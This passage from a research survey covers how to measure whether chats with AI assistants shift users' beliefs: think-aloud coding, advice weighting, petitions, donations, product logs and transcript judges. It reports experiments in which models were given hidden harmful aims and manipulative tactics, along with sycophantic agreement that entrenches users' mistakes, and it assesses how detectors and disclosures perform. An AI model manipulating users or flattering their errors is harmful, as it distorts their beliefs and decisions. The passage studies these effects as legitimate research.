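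Researchers should collect the second belief rating before replaying the conversation with participants, because discussing the transcript can change the belief. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, participants filled in the final questionnaire after the walkthrough interview, so their answers may partly reflect it.

In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), participants typed notes as they chatted, and the AI never saw them. Writing down their reactions to each reply is close to thinking aloud, but participants also had to explain why they sent each message, which is a Level 3 request.

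### Running and coding a session

After the first belief rating, the participant practises thinking aloud on an unrelated task. Ericsson and Simon suggest multiplying 24 by 36. This produces fragments such as "carry the 2" and helps people break the habit of explaining themselves to a listener. For the chat, the participant is told to say whatever comes to mind and not to explain it.

If the person falls silent for more than a few seconds, the researcher gives a neutral prompt. Russo and colleagues used "Please tell me what you are thinking", and needed it only about once in 50 problems. "Did that convince you?" would be a bad prompt because it reveals what the researcher is looking for, and people can say yes without remembering being convinced.

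The researcher records voice and screen on the same clock, divides the speech into remarks and attaches each remark to the sentence the person was reading. Coders then label the remarks. A simple scheme for studying belief has five codes:

- Accepts: takes something in the reply as true.
- Doubts: questions something in the reply.
- Checks: looks for evidence elsewhere, or asks the assistant for it.
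- Defers: leaves the judgement to the assistant or to somebody else.
- Restates own view: repeats an opinion held before the chat.

The table applies the codes to an invented recording of Colin as he reads the answer to his question about the fastest antibiotic.

| What he is reading | What he says | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors often prescribe these drugs for sinus infections | "So they do give people these" | Accepts |
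| They also prescribe them for chest infections | "Antibiotics shift a cold, I've always said so" | Restates own view |
| The same sentence again | "Hang on, is a cold that kind of infection?" | Doubts |
| He should see a doctor about the dose | "Fine, the doctor will know" | Defers |

None of the remarks counts as a check. Colin has a doubt that could have led him to the truth, but he drops it without typing it, so the transcript contains no sign of it. The assistant never said that antibiotics shorten colds. He seems to have inferred it from the sentence about sinus infections, so the assistant might correct this by adding that these drugs don't act on the viruses that cause colds. To test this, a researcher could show the longer reply to a random half of a new group and compare the shifts in belief.

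The study still needs belief ratings before and after the conversation, because the codes do not measure how far a belief moved. Someone who restates a view may be growing surer of it or may have been just as sure for years.

Coding also takes judgement. "Fine, the doctor will know" could pass for acceptance, and a coder who knows which chatbot is the sycophantic one may find acceptance everywhere. Two people should therefore code the same recordings separately, ideally without knowing which assistant the participant used. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance:

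**κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)**

Here *p*ₒ is the share of remarks on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned codes at random in their usual proportions. If both coders label 90% of remarks "accepts" and 10% "doubts", they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Even if they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17.

Recent studies vary in how strictly they check that coders agree. Bo and colleagues coded what students did with the chatbots' advice and refined their codes until kappa reached at least 0.60, but one of the two coders had led the experiment. Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, accepted 0.63 on a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and a single researcher then coded all the transcripts. Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While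 Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, had two coders discuss their differences until they agreed, and calculated no agreement statistic.

### Whether people know what changed their minds

The classic objection to asking people about their thinking comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argue that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements and instead offer whatever cause seems plausible. In a 1931 experiment they describe, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, the psychologist Norman Maier casually set one cord swinging, and within 45 seconds the person typically thought of making a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Everyone who had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, said that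 it had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment in which Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups of three who shared an opinion, joined by a fourth student whom the researchers had told to argue the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. When asked to recall their original opinion, they remembered, on average, having opposed it all along, even though they knew the researchers would check. No student reported that the discussion had changed their mind. A researcher who doesn't record people's opinions before a chat, and only asks afterwards whether it influenced them, could therefore miss a complete reversal.

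Ericsson and Simon reply that such errors arise when researchers ask people about things they never attended to, so people have to infer an answer instead of remembering one. When Colin thinks aloud, he only has to say what is in his mind, and the researcher works out what caused his belief. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can name a cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible, as a striking fact might be. But thinking aloud can still miss influences that people don't notice. If the assistant's warm tone makes Colin surer, he may never mention it, and his silence isn't evidence that the tone had no effect.

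Most of the evidence on whether talking changes thinking supports Ericsson and Simon. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it.

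An average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. Russo and colleagues found no significant overall difference in accuracy between thinking aloud and working silently across four tasks. But thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between gambles and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers mentally. Ericsson and Simon's theory is consistent with lower accuracy in addition, which puts a heavy load on memory, but not with the change in the gambling task. Each figure compares groups of only six students, so the true effects could be much smaller. Russo and colleagues conclude that researchers should test whether thinking aloud changes performance instead of relying on the theory to rule it out.

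Most of this research measured how well people performed, so it can't show how thinking aloud affects people's beliefs during a chat. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to think aloud or stay silent while they chat, then comparing how far their beliefs shift. If shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups' average shifts. The studies by Bo, Mayerhofer, Ramesh and their colleagues each had fewer than 25 participants in total.

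### What chatbot users say and do

Mayerhofer and colleagues ran one of the few recent think-aloud studies of chatbot users that measured belief before and after the conversation. They gave 22 people four yes-or-no health questions and a screen with a search engine on one side and a chatbot on the other. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. People answered each question and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, thought aloud as they looked for information, and then answered and rated their confidence again.

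| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |

Confidence rose on all four questions, and on the first two most people ended up wrong. They had been close to guessing at the start, so they gained false beliefs rather than becoming surer of old ones. The chatbot is also hard to blame, since people relied on it alone in only 4 of the 44 attempts at those two questions. Nobody did the tasks silently, so the study can't show whether thinking aloud contributed.

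In the recordings of the 17 attempts that used only the chatbot, just one person checked anything. They asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim, and ended up with the right answer. Another participant noticed that the chatbot gave no source, laughed, and decided to trust it "100%" anyway. People who used only the chatbot had started out more confident than those who used both tools, though this may be because they preferred the chatbot for easier questions.

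Checking did not noticeably improve accuracy either. Across all 88 attempts, the correlation between checking in at least one way and being right was 0.03. People may have checked more when a question was hard, which would hide a benefit. But many of the checks were weak. The most common was looking at where an article came from, and another was comparing what it said with what the person already believed.

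Ramesh and colleagues saw something similar when 15 people used a chatbot to research imagined health problems. Five of them began with trial questions to see whether the answers matched what they already knew. A mistaken person who tests an assistant this way may distrust it for giving correct answers. Another risk appeared when one participant, given a list of possible causes, said they could "start with the first cause and then convince myself" that it was the right one. Ramesh and colleagues were studying the mental effort of using a chatbot, not changes in belief, so the remark is only a clue to how a belief might form. They also encouraged participants to explain how they interpreted the replies, which may have made participants more reflective than usual.

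Bo and colleagues also measured belief, but had students think aloud only during the quiz and survey after each chat. The students' remarks can help explain the second ratings, but they can't show when during the chat a belief changed.

Doubting and checking need separate codes because people often doubt an answer without checking it. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), eight participants expressed scepticism about ChatGPT's charts and analysis, but participants rarely verified its output. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) asked people after a task how they had decided whether to check a chatbot's answers. Of 199 people, 33 said they always checked, 115 said they checked in some circumstances, and 51 did not mention checking. Most described relying on intuition, checking when an answer sounded wrong. An answer that agrees with someone's mistake will usually sound right to them, so people who check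 this way are likely to miss the answers that entrench their errors.

### Larger samples, AI interviewers and simulated users

Ramesh and colleagues paid each participant $20 for an hour with two scenarios. A researcher monitored every session, and two coders then corrected the automatic transcripts while watching the recordings. This labour is the main reason think-aloud studies are small.

Software can now do much of the work of transcribing and annotating think-aloud recordings. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps for recordings of 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine numbers to make 24. Remarks about arithmetic are relatively easy to annotate, because a phrase such as "six times four" has one meaning. In a study of belief, "fine" may mean that a participant agrees or has stopped reading, so human coders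 would need to check a sizeable sample of the software's labels.

An AI can also conduct interviews. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude-based tool, Anthropic Interviewer, had interviewed 1,250 professionals about using AI at work. A similar tool could ask thousands of users to talk through a conversation they had just finished. But they would still be explaining their thinking afterwards, so they might misremember it or invent reasons. People's accounts may also differ from what they do. In Anthropic's interviews, most people described AI as helping them with their work, but in its earlier analysis of Claude conversations, people handed over whole tasks about as often as they worked on them with Claude.

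An AI interviewer may be sycophantic too. If Colin says the chat confirmed what he suspected, and the interviewer warmly agrees, the interview will strengthen his mistaken belief. Researchers should take the second rating before the interview starts and have human interviewers question a random share of the participants for comparison.

Simulated participants would be cheaper still. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested how lifelike simulated remarks are by comparing them with 630 that ten students had made while solving chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to play a novice and produce the student's next remark. The model's remarks were much longer than the real ones and followed more smoothly from what came before. Where a student had said only "Two atoms", the model began to lay out a complete solution step by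 step.

The model also overestimated how often the students would succeed, putting their average chance of getting a step right at 69% when they got about 36% right. When Borchers and colleagues gave it more context, including the problem and the tutor's feedback, its estimate rose to 83% and its remarks became even smoother compared with the students'. A smaller open-source model had the same faults. The instructions were deliberately brief, so detailed prompts or training on real recordings might give better results.

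Simulated remarks may already be good enough for practising a coding scheme, but they are a poor substitute for recordings of people whose beliefs are changing, because much of the evidence is in hesitations and unfinished thoughts. The most useful remark in Colin's recording was a doubt he never followed up. A model that tends to write complete explanations would probably have resolved that doubt when simulating his remarks.

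## Using behaviour as evidence of belief

What people do depends on what they want as well as what they believe, so researchers who use an action as a behavioural proxy for belief have to consider what else could have caused it. Suppose Colin phones his doctor the next morning and asks for antibiotics. The call looks like good evidence that he thinks they work, because he isn't filling in a questionnaire or trying to please a researcher. But he might think they have only a small chance of helping and ask anyway, because he has a wedding on Saturday and calling is easy.

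| Action | What it requires | What could produce it besides a change of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an answer | A click | Guessing, or going along with the assistant |
| Following advice | Effort over days or weeks | A plan the person already had |
| Signing a petition | A name and an email address | Earlier support, plus a reminder to act on it |
| Donating | Money | Generosity, or a wish to look generous |
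| Performing well later without help | Knowledge or skill | Easier questions, or more effort |

### Weight of advice

When a question has a numerical answer, psychologists often measure how far a person moves towards the advice they receive:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

Suppose Colin guesses that a cold lasts 4 days, an assistant tells him 10, and he settles on 7. His weight of advice is 0.5, because he moved 3 of the 6 days towards the assistant's answer. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the advice, and 1 would mean he adopted it completely. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revising their forecasts gave an average weight of 0.38 to advice from what the study calls enterprise AI.

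The measure is easy to use and doesn't require a right answer. But some people move away from the advice, which gives a negative weight, and others overshoot it, which gives a weight above 1. Researchers commonly change these values to 0 and 1, so someone who reacts to contradiction by moving further away gets the same weight as someone who ignored the advice.

A worse problem arises when the assistant agrees with the user. If Colin already thinks a cold lasts 4 days and the assistant tells him the same, the denominator is zero and his weight of advice is undefined. If the advice is close to the user's first estimate, small differences in the final estimate change the weight a lot. Someone who starts at 70, is told 72 and ends at 75 has a weight of 2.5, but if they end at 69 it is −0.5.

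Advice that agrees with people can still affect them. In the first of six experiments in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), 27 students estimated distances between European capitals. They then saw a figure supposedly from a skilled adviser, which was really their own estimate raised or lowered by between 5% and 75%. When the advice was closest to their own figure, students kept their estimate about 80% of the time, which gives the advice a weight of zero. Yet their confidence also rose most here, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale according to the fitted curve. When the advice was more than 35% to 40% away, the average change in confidence was not detectably different from zero.

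Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, found that when a good adviser largely agreed with people, their best guesses and accuracy hardly changed, but they became significantly more confident. People are usually overconfident already, so such advice can make them more so.

Weight of advice would therefore not measure the change in Colin, who kept his answer while his confidence rose from 65% to 95%. A researcher could apply the formula to his confidence instead, but only if the assistant had stated a probability of its own, which it doesn't do in an ordinary chat. If it had claimed to be 100% sure, his weight of advice would be 30/35, or 0.86.

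*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* proposes a measure that compares the probabilities people give to every possible answer before and after the advice. Suppose Colin's best guess stays at 4 days, but the chance he gives to "between 3 and 5 days" rises from 50% to 90%. The new measure would register this change. However, people have to give several probabilities instead of one number, which takes longer and is harder to fit into a chat.

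### When the assistant is always wrong

If a question has only two possible answers, researchers can count how many people switch to the one the assistant argued for. Some people would switch anyway, because they were guessing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* estimates how many with a simple formula, in which *c* is a person's confidence in their first answer, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty:

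**probability of switching by chance = (1 − *c*) / 2**

In one experiment, people talked to an AI about the question they were least sure of, on which their confidence averaged 23%. About 90% of them switched, compared with the about 38% expected by chance alone.

A later experiment with 420 students tested whether people notice that an assistant is unreliable. Each student had five rounds of advice, and about half of the students received it in conversation. In the first four rounds, one version of the assistant always argued for the right answer and another for the wrong one. In the fifth, both versions argued for a wrong answer, and the researchers chose a question that the student had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many of those who had conversations gave up their right answer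 in the fifth round.

| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Feedback after each conversation | 67% | 21% |

Without feedback, people trusted an assistant that had always been wrong at least as much as one that had been right so far. The ten-point gap could easily be chance, since the two groups had only 97 people in total. With feedback, people learned how reliable their assistant was, but this made those with the good assistant more likely to be misled when it finally made a mistake.

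People were somewhat sensitive to errors. In the first four conversations without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of the people it disagreed with when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. But people who resisted a false claim didn't become more careful about the next one. In an earlier experiment, participants without feedback rated the bad assistant as wrong more often than the good one, but still followed both about equally on the last question.

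Colin is unlikely to get useful feedback. If he takes antibiotics, his cold will clear up in a week or so, as it would have without them, and he may see this as proof that they worked.

Some students saw only a line stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. Of these, 17% gave up their right answer in the fifth round, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Chance would account for about 3%. Comparing a conversation with a bare hint helps separate the effect of the discussion from deference to an AI.

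The published analysis of switching covers only conversations in which the assistant disagreed with the student. But in two of the first four rounds, the assistant that was always wrong agreed with each student's mistakes. Those conversations are the most likely to entrench an error, and switching can't measure that effect because the student already holds the assistant's answer. The students also rated their confidence before and after, so the study's public data could show whether they became surer of these mistakes.

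### Following advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,302 people in Britain talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group.

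The first figure on its own would greatly exaggerate the AI's influence, because well over half of the people who had only chatted about hobbies gave the same answer. The difference of 16 percentage points doesn't isolate that influence either, because chats about hobbies also produce suggestions, and trying a new recipe is easier than confronting a manager. Still, more than 60% reported acting on advice rated high-stakes by an automated system, so people weren't following only trivial advice.

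All these figures rely on people's own reports, and nobody checked what they did. People may forget, or say yes to seem consistent. They may also have planned the action before the chat. Asking about intentions straight after the chat is easier, but intentions are further from behaviour than reports of past actions are. In *Tailored to you* (2026), for instance, people rated how much they agreed that they would act on the chatbot's advice that day.

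Even a confirmed action can be hard to interpret. The assistant suggested that Colin see a doctor about the dose. If he goes, he has followed its advice while holding a false belief about antibiotics, which the doctor may well correct. If he stays at home, he may have changed his mind about antibiotics or just felt better. A researcher could ask him before the chat what he plans to do about his cold and why, then ask again a week later. A change of plan would be better evidence than his saying that he followed advice, and his reasons would help show whether his belief had changed too.

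### Signing a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how changes in attitude relate to changes in action. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part more than once, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions for causes such as nuclear disarmament, pig welfare and child poverty. The conversations averaged about seven minutes, and a control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

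Afterwards, people who said they were willing to sign could go to a signing page. To sign, they had to enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. This is a much stricter test than asking people whether they would sign.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. Unlike the control conversations, they urged people to sign, and these effects include the influence of that urging. A person who already supported the cause may have signed because they were urged to, without any change in belief.

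The first experiment also measured other actions. People gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their participation bonus. They also made 2.3 more clicks in a dull task that earned the organisation up to £3, but this effect was no longer significant without the child poverty petition. How much an AI influences behaviour therefore depends on which behaviour the researcher chooses to measure.

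Whether someone signs is also less informative than a rating because it can only be yes or no. If half the control group would sign anyway, a study needs about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in signing. In the previous section's example, detecting a 5-point difference in a belief rating took about 250 people per group.

### The gap between attitudes and actions

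Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, they combined five models with three kinds of persuasive instructions, making 15 conditions. For each condition, they calculated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

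But 15 and 8 conditions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. A strong positive correlation between attitudes and signatures is therefore unlikely, at least in the first experiment, but a moderate relationship remains possible in both.

Measurement error also makes such correlations look weaker than they are. The eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. Judging by the test statistic Hackenburg and colleagues report, chance would produce roughly a third of the variation among these effects even if the strategies were equally good.

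The results for particular strategies are better evidence of a gap between attitudes and behaviour. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was the most effective way to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures. Across the conditions in both experiments, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.87 and 0.85) but hardly at all with signatures (−0.15 and −0.16). The difference between those correlations is too large to be explained by the small number of conditions, at least in the first experiment.

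Given these results, a developer who chose the model with the smallest effect on attitudes could not assume that it would also have the smallest effect on behaviour. The correlations compare average effects across conditions, so they do not show that attitudes and actions are unrelated within a person. In every condition, the people who came to support the petition may still have been more likely to sign it.

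Hackenburg and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing persuasion, which changes the minds of people who disagree or are unsure, from mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act. In their exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and signing increased mainly among those who had. The researchers found that the ceiling of their seven-point attitude scale didn't account for this pattern.

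A signature is therefore better evidence of what someone favours than of whether a conversation changed their view. The opposite pattern appeared in the conspiracy experiments described earlier, where some models changed people's beliefs far more than their willingness to post about them.

### Donating money

Donations are harder than ratings to explain as politeness, because they cost the person money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional fundraisers. In one experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked by text with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Others first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what donations achieve, or had a neutral conversation with an AI.

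Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. People may have given more because they had come to believe that small donations do a lot of good. They may also have felt they had committed themselves during the chat, or found it easy to part with a bonus they had only just received. People rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how the conversation had influenced them, including those about emotion, regret and commitment. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these scores may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so the ratings can't show which influence mattered.

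About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people another chance to donate and found no remaining effect from either Claude or the canvassers. In three related experiments on political attitudes, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months but was still detectable. The two results are hard to compare directly because the questions and delays differed. Still, a donation made minutes after a conversation is weak evidence of a lasting change in what someone believes.

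An AI that has no instructions to raise money may not affect donations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. People who discussed the decision with ChatGPT chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the data are compatible with ChatGPT lowering donations by up to £10 compared with no advice.

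Participants nevertheless rated ChatGPT much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. A researcher relying on these ratings would have expected the AI to change what people did.

The conversations may have affected people's thinking even though their donations didn't change. ChatGPT endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. If someone intends to give £20, hears that this is a fine choice and then gives £20, their behaviour hasn't changed, but they may be much surer of their decision. Like weight of advice, this measure can't detect the effect of agreement. To detect it, Maier and colleagues would have needed to ask people how confident they were in their decision before and after the chat.

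### Later performance without help

Someone who has learned something from an assistant should be able to use it without the assistant. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this by following 67 people for a month. In sessions two weeks apart, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot designed to argue for the correct answer, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

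| Measure of accuracy | Change |
|---|---|
| Same items, after the discussion compared with before it | +21 points on average |
| New items at the end of a session, last session compared with first | −15.3 points |
| Items at the start of a session, last session compared with first | −6.8 points (not significant) |

The chatbot corrected many individual errors, but people didn't get better at spotting fake news on their own. The decline at the end of sessions came almost entirely from fake items, which people increasingly mistook for real ones.

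It is less clear that using the chatbot made people worse. If they had lost a skill, they should also have done worse when they came back two weeks later, but the fall at the start of sessions was small enough to be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot may explain part of the steeper fall at the end of sessions. The study also had no group that judged news for a month without AI, so growing boredom or harder items could have contributed. Of the original 105 participants, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks, so those who remained may not have been typical.

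Later performance is more useful for testing entrenchment if the new questions depend on the same mistaken belief. A researcher could give Colin a list of illnesses a week after his chat and ask which ones antibiotics treat. If he ticks flu, which is also caused by a virus, he may be applying the same mistake to a new case. He would have no earlier answer about flu to repeat just to be consistent. The researcher would still need to ask people who had a control conversation the same questions, because many of them will tick flu too.

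### What a product could log

The studies above gave people tasks and recorded what they did. A company that runs an assistant could instead look for signs of belief in its ordinary logs. The actions below are somewhat related to whether the user accepted a reply, whereas a thumbs-up records whether the user liked it.

| Action in the log | What it may show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
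| Asking the same question again | Doubt about the first answer | Losing the earlier chat |
| Opening a cited source | Checking a claim | Looking for more detail |
| Editing the assistant's text | Rejecting part of it | Changing the style |
| Returning to correct the assistant | Learning that it was wrong | Testing it, or being mistaken |

The company behind a product can observe only some of these actions. It may never know if the user copies a reply into an email and edits it there, or checks a claim with a search engine. Conversation length is easy to record, but in the experiments with the always-wrong assistant, longer conversations were either no more persuasive or slightly less so.

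Changes in a user's language may also be a sign that their beliefs have shifted. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with an AI and then wrote advice about it. Their advice shared more words with the replies they had received than with comparable replies to other people. This shows that people picked up the AI's wording, but someone can repeat a phrase without being convinced by the argument behind it.

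Agreement is no easier to interpret. Rani and colleagues found that people's use of agreeing phrases such as "that makes sense" rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over a month. The researchers see this as a possible sign of overreliance, but it could also have been sensible, because their chatbot was nearly always right.

For detecting entrenchment, the main difficulty is that all four actions in the table are signs of doubt or correction, and a user who has become surer of a mistake has no reason to do any of them. Colin thanked the assistant and left. Most satisfied users with accurate answers do the same. Suppose 5% of conversations entrench an error, and that users show no sign of doubt in 90% of those conversations and in 60% of the others. The share of conversations without a sign of doubt that entrenched an error would be:

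**(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 7%**

Knowing that a user showed no doubt would raise the estimated risk only from 5% to 7%. Colin's later behaviour may be more informative. If he returns in a month to ask how long his daughter should take antibiotics for her cold, he is taking the false belief for granted and acting on it. But he held that belief before the first chat, so even that question wouldn't show that the assistant had strengthened it.

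To validate any of these signs, a company would have to compare it with direct measurements of belief. The company could invite a random sample of users to rate a few statements, including some common misconceptions, before and after a conversation, and with their consent link the ratings to the logs. Some users should have a control conversation. Others should use the assistant without giving ratings, so that the company can check whether rating statements makes people open more sources or ask again.

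The company could then test whether an action predicts belief shifts in users whose data it hadn't used to find the pattern. It should test this separately for people who began with a mistaken belief, and especially for those whose assistant agreed with them. An action that predicts belief shifts among users in general might only pick out people who learned something true.

The sign would also have to be reliable across models. If a new version displays its sources more prominently, users may open more of them without becoming any more careful about what they believe. The company would need to measure many versions to find out whether errors become entrenched less often when users check more sources. Even with 50 versions, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.68.

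## Estimating belief change from the transcript

Most users never answer questions about their beliefs, but every chat leaves a transcript, which a language model can read in seconds for a small fraction of the cost of a survey. If a model acting as a transcript judge could infer from Colin's chat that his belief had risen from 65% to 95%, a company could measure belief shifts without surveying users.

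Researchers have used transcript judges for three tasks that are easy to confuse:

- Detecting manipulative language: finding tactics such as guilt or false urgency in the assistant's replies.
- Detecting a stated change: finding where a user says something like "you've convinced me".
- Predicting a belief shift: estimating how far the user's private rating moved.

A judge can be good at detecting manipulative tactics or stated changes in belief and still be useless at estimating how much a belief changed. Colin's rating rose by 30 points, although his assistant used no manipulative tactics and he never said he had become surer. A judge that detected every tactic and every stated change would find nothing in his chat.

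### Manipulative language and the size of the shift

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called PUPPET to find out whether manipulation detectors also pick up belief shifts. It comes from conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each person chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For that question, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with the model and rated the statement again.

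In four of the study's six conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as steering people towards risky investments) or beneficial, and could use tactics such as flattery or scarcity. In the other two, it gave balanced advice. In half of the conditions, the model also had a profile of the person, including their personality and values. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief.

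The researchers then had GPT-4o rate all the conversations using prompts from earlier work on detecting deception, manipulation and unethical persuasion. They compared nine scores with the size of each person's belief shift. A 1-to-5 rating of overall persuasiveness had the strongest correlation, at 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The other eight correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, and none differed significantly from zero.

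Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language. The comparison was also hard, because the size of a shift includes random slider movements and shifts away from the view the model was promoting. A detector might do better at predicting whether people moved toward that view. But a company using these scores to find the conversations that changed people's minds most would do little better than picking at random.

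*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a similar gap between tactics and effects. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, UK and India. The researchers instructed one version to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics. They gave another version the goal without those instructions and told it not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, a transcript judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed people's views more often than static information cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed views.

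On finance and health, the version instructed to manipulate had a larger effect on some measures. The researchers ran the judge only on the policy conversations, where they had checked it against human ratings, so they could not test whether the tactics explained those differences. A count of tactics may therefore help describe how an assistant behaves, but it can't replace measuring how that behaviour affects people.

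### Showing users the tactics

Detecting tactics could still be useful if it helped people resist them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested this in an experiment with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of them saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked replies that used a tactic, and users could click to see the tactic's name, the wording involved and the aim it might serve.

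People moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. Some of the movement in both groups may have been regression to the mean, because the researchers had people discuss topics on which they had given low ratings. If regression to the mean accounted for 3 points of each shift, the disclosures removed nearly all of the chatbot's effect.

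The labels came from the chatbot itself, which had to choose a tactic before writing each reply, so the result doesn't show that a transcript judge could provide this protection. The researchers had first tried using a language model to infer the tactics from the text, but it barely agreed with two human annotators (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49), so part of the problem is that people disagree about which tactics a reply uses.

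The experiment also can't show whether the labels had any effect beyond that of the general warning, because no group saw the warning without the labels. As with the warnings described earlier, some people may also have been influenced without admitting it.

On a separate slider, people rated how sure they were of their belief rating, and this certainty rose by about 11 points in both groups. The disclosures kept people from moving towards the chatbot's aim, but not from becoming surer of their views. For someone who started with a mistaken belief, that could be entrenchment, which the belief rating alone would not have shown.

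### When people say a reply changed their mind

Users occasionally say they have changed their minds, and a judge can easily find these statements. But many people change their minds without saying so, and some say so to be polite. Language models can also show one stance in a conversation and report another in a separate rating. In *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), which studied models talking to each other, the two matched in only about a third of observations.

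On ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum from which Wu and colleagues took their opinions, posters mark any reply that changes their mind with a delta (Δ). *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used these marks to test eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but the poster had marked only one. The models read the post and one reply at a time, without the poster's response, and judged whether the reply would change the poster's mind.

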